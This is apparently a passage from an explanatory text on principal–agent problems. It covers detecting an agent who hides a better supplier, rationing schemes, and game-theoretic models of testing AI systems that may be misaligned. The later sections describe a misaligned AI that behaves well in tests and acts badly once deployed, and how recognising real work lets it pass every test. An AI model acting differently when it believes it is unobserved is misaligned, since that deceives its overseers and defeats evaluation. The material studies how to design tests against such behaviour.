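The copy given the person's past choices matched 74% of their new ones, and the copy given their instructions matched 71%. The researchers didn't tell people that their new choices would be used to score the copies, because people might then have chosen to fit their own instructions. Since the AI had no stake in the lotteries, a mismatch was probably a misunderstanding. When Ellis and Huang asked people which copy should choose for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. Most of them would have needed a test like this to know which copy served them better.

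### Three proposals of A in a row

A company with no tests and no comparable choices still has the agent's past proposals. Suppose B is available 70% of the time, independently from job to job. A loyal and diligent agent proposes A only when B is missing, so she does this three times running with probability

0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%.

If the company thought at first that one agent in ten was careless and the rest were faithful, one proposal of A raises the probability that this agent is careless to 27%, and three in a row raise it to about 80%. The company still can't tell from these proposals whether she overlooked B or hid it.

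The 2.7% applies only to three proposals that the company picked out in advance. If it watches for any three A's in a row among 20 proposals, a faithful agent has about a 31% chance of producing them. Counting how often the agent proposes A is a fairer test. A faithful agent proposes A ten or more times out of 20 only 4.8% of the time, while an agent who hides B half the time does so about 95% of the time. If the agent hides B only one time in ten, the company needs about 275 proposals for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to catch her 80% of the time, compared with the 16 it needed with planted tests.

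The decisions also need to be independent, because a single cause can explain several of them. If B closes for two months after a fire, three proposals of A in that period are no more suspicious than one.

The base rate is a bigger difficulty. If B were really available only 40% of the time, a faithful agent would propose A three times running in 21.6% of cases. The company may not know how often B is available, and it can't learn this from the agent. If B is available 70% of the time and she hides it half the time, her proposals look exactly like those of a faithful agent in a market where B is available 35% of the time, and the company can't tell the two cases apart however many proposals it sees. It needs a figure from elsewhere, such as B's own order book or the proposals of other purchasing agents, though those proposals help only if the other agents aren't hiding B too.

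### Rationing the proposals of A

If the company does know the base rate, it can use that knowledge to change what the agent proposes as well as to catch her. Suppose it gives her 100 jobs at once and accepts A at most 30 times. She sees where B is available before she proposes anything. Each accepted A gains her 2 where B is available, because she gets 9 instead of 7, and 9 where B is missing, because she would otherwise get nothing. So she saves her A's for the jobs without B, which is where the company wants them.

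A ration that is right on average will sometimes be wrong by chance. If B is missing from only 25 jobs, she has five A's to spare and hides B five times. If it is missing from 35, the company has to turn down A in five jobs and gets nothing from them. These errors matter less as the number of jobs grows:

| Jobs | Times the company accepts A | Company's average per job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 67.4 |
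| 100 | 30 | 71.2 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 72.4 |
| No limit | 30% | approaches 73 |

With a loyal agent, the company would average 73 per job. Over 100 jobs, it can raise its average to about 72.2 by accepting A only 24 times, because it loses 90 when the agent hides B but only 10 when it refuses A. This is almost the same average as under the best approval rule for a single job, which accepts A with probability 7/9, but the company no longer has to draw lots or know how much each supplier is worth to the agent. The limit works as long as the agent prefers a contract with B to no contract.

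Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved a much more general result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. In their scheme, people face many independent copies of the same decision and report their preferences in each. They can report anything in a single case, but across all the cases, each kind of report must appear as often as the known probabilities imply. Someone who can say "this one matters greatly to me" in only three cases out of ten has a reason to say it when it is true. As the number of decisions grows, the outcome approaches the best that could be achieved if everyone's preferences were public.

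The scheme depends on the company knowing those probabilities. Suppose the company accepts 30 A's out of 100 because it believes that B is available 70% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, the agent can propose A about 20 times when B is available, and the company averages about 73 instead of the 91 a loyal agent would have earned it. If the true figure is 40%, the company turns down about 30 contracts with A when nothing better is available.

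A suspicious company can create a ration by accident. Suppose it tells the agent that it will investigate anyone who proposes A ten or more times out of 20. She can then avoid investigation by stopping at nine, three more than a faithful agent needs on average. If she fears the investigation enough to propose nothing after that, the company averages only about 59 per job.

### Testing an AI system that may be pretending

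A principal can test an AI system thousands of times before deploying it, but a system with aims of its own could behave well until the tests are over. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a principal can achieve if the AI can't tell whether it is in a test. A principal could arrange this by running identical copies of the system, or by resetting its memory after each task. Game theorists say that a player who forgets its earlier moves has *imperfect recall*.

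In their model, the AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the principal doesn't know which. In each task it takes a good action or a bad one. Only its action after deployment has consequences:

| | Good action | Bad action | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal** | G | −1 | 0 |
| **Aligned AI** | G | −1 | 0 |
| **Misaligned AI** | −1 | R | 0 |

A misaligned AI that recognises tests takes the good action in all of them and the bad one once deployed, so the tests are worthless. If it can't distinguish them, it has to take the good action with the same probability p every time. Suppose the principal runs N tests and deploys the AI only if it takes the good action in all of them. The misaligned AI then expects

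pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p].

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what it gets if deployed. With p = 1 it always passes but can never do what it wants, and with p = 0 it never passes. Its best choice is in between:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

More tests make the AI behave better, since p rises with N. They also give it more chances to fail, and this effect is always the stronger one. The chance that a misaligned AI passes every test is:

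| Number of tests | R = 1 | R = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.2% |

Sometimes the principal can do better than refusing to deploy misaligned systems. If R = 9 and G = 1, the AI would take the good action almost 90% of the time in order to be deployed. A principal with a great many tests can require a share just below that, deploy any AI that meets it, and average about 0.8 from a misaligned one. But the principal must be willing to refuse an AI that took the good action in only 85% of tests, even though deploying it would still be worthwhile. If the AI expects the principal to relent, the threat won't work. Chen and colleagues show that a principal who can't commit in advance can do no better than deploying only aligned systems.

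Resetting the AI's memory matters most when the principal can't commit to a testing scheme. A principal who can commit does equally well by letting the AI remember everything and choosing the number of tests at random, so that the AI can't be sure whether a task is a test. Without commitment, this fails because after the largest possible number of tests, the AI knows that the next task is real and takes the bad action. A principal who foresees this will deploy only an AI it would have trusted without any tests.

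The model assumes that the principal can simulate the real task convincingly and can tell good actions from bad ones in the test. Both are easier for a mathematical proof than for a business plan that takes years to succeed or fail. The model also assumes that an aligned AI never makes mistakes. An aligned AI that got 1% of tasks wrong would fail at least one of 50 tests about 39% of the time, so a principal who insists on a perfect record would reject many honest systems.

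### When the AI recognises the test

AI models sometimes recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Developers have since reported models remarking in their written reasoning that a task looks artificial. Such a model may behave better than usual because it suspects someone is checking, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a warning of this kind about its simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

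Chen and colleagues extend their model to an AI that sees clues about whether it is in a test or doing real work. With enough tests, the principal can still screen out nearly every misaligned system, provided that every clue the AI might see in real work also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The method can therefore work even if the AI recognises most of its tests. If it recognises 90 tests out of 100 and behaves perfectly in those, the other ten work roughly as ten tests did before. A misaligned AI with R = 9 would then pass about 13% of the time, instead of almost never.

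An AI that can recognise real work undermines testing far more than one that can recognise tests. Suppose real tasks always involve a payment that the AI can confirm with a bank, and tests never do. A misaligned AI can then take the good action until it sees a confirmed payment, and so pass every test. If the testers add a convincing payment to one test in 1,000, the AI can no longer be sure that a task with a payment is real, but the testers will need thousands of tests to see how it behaves in more than a handful of cases that it takes for real.
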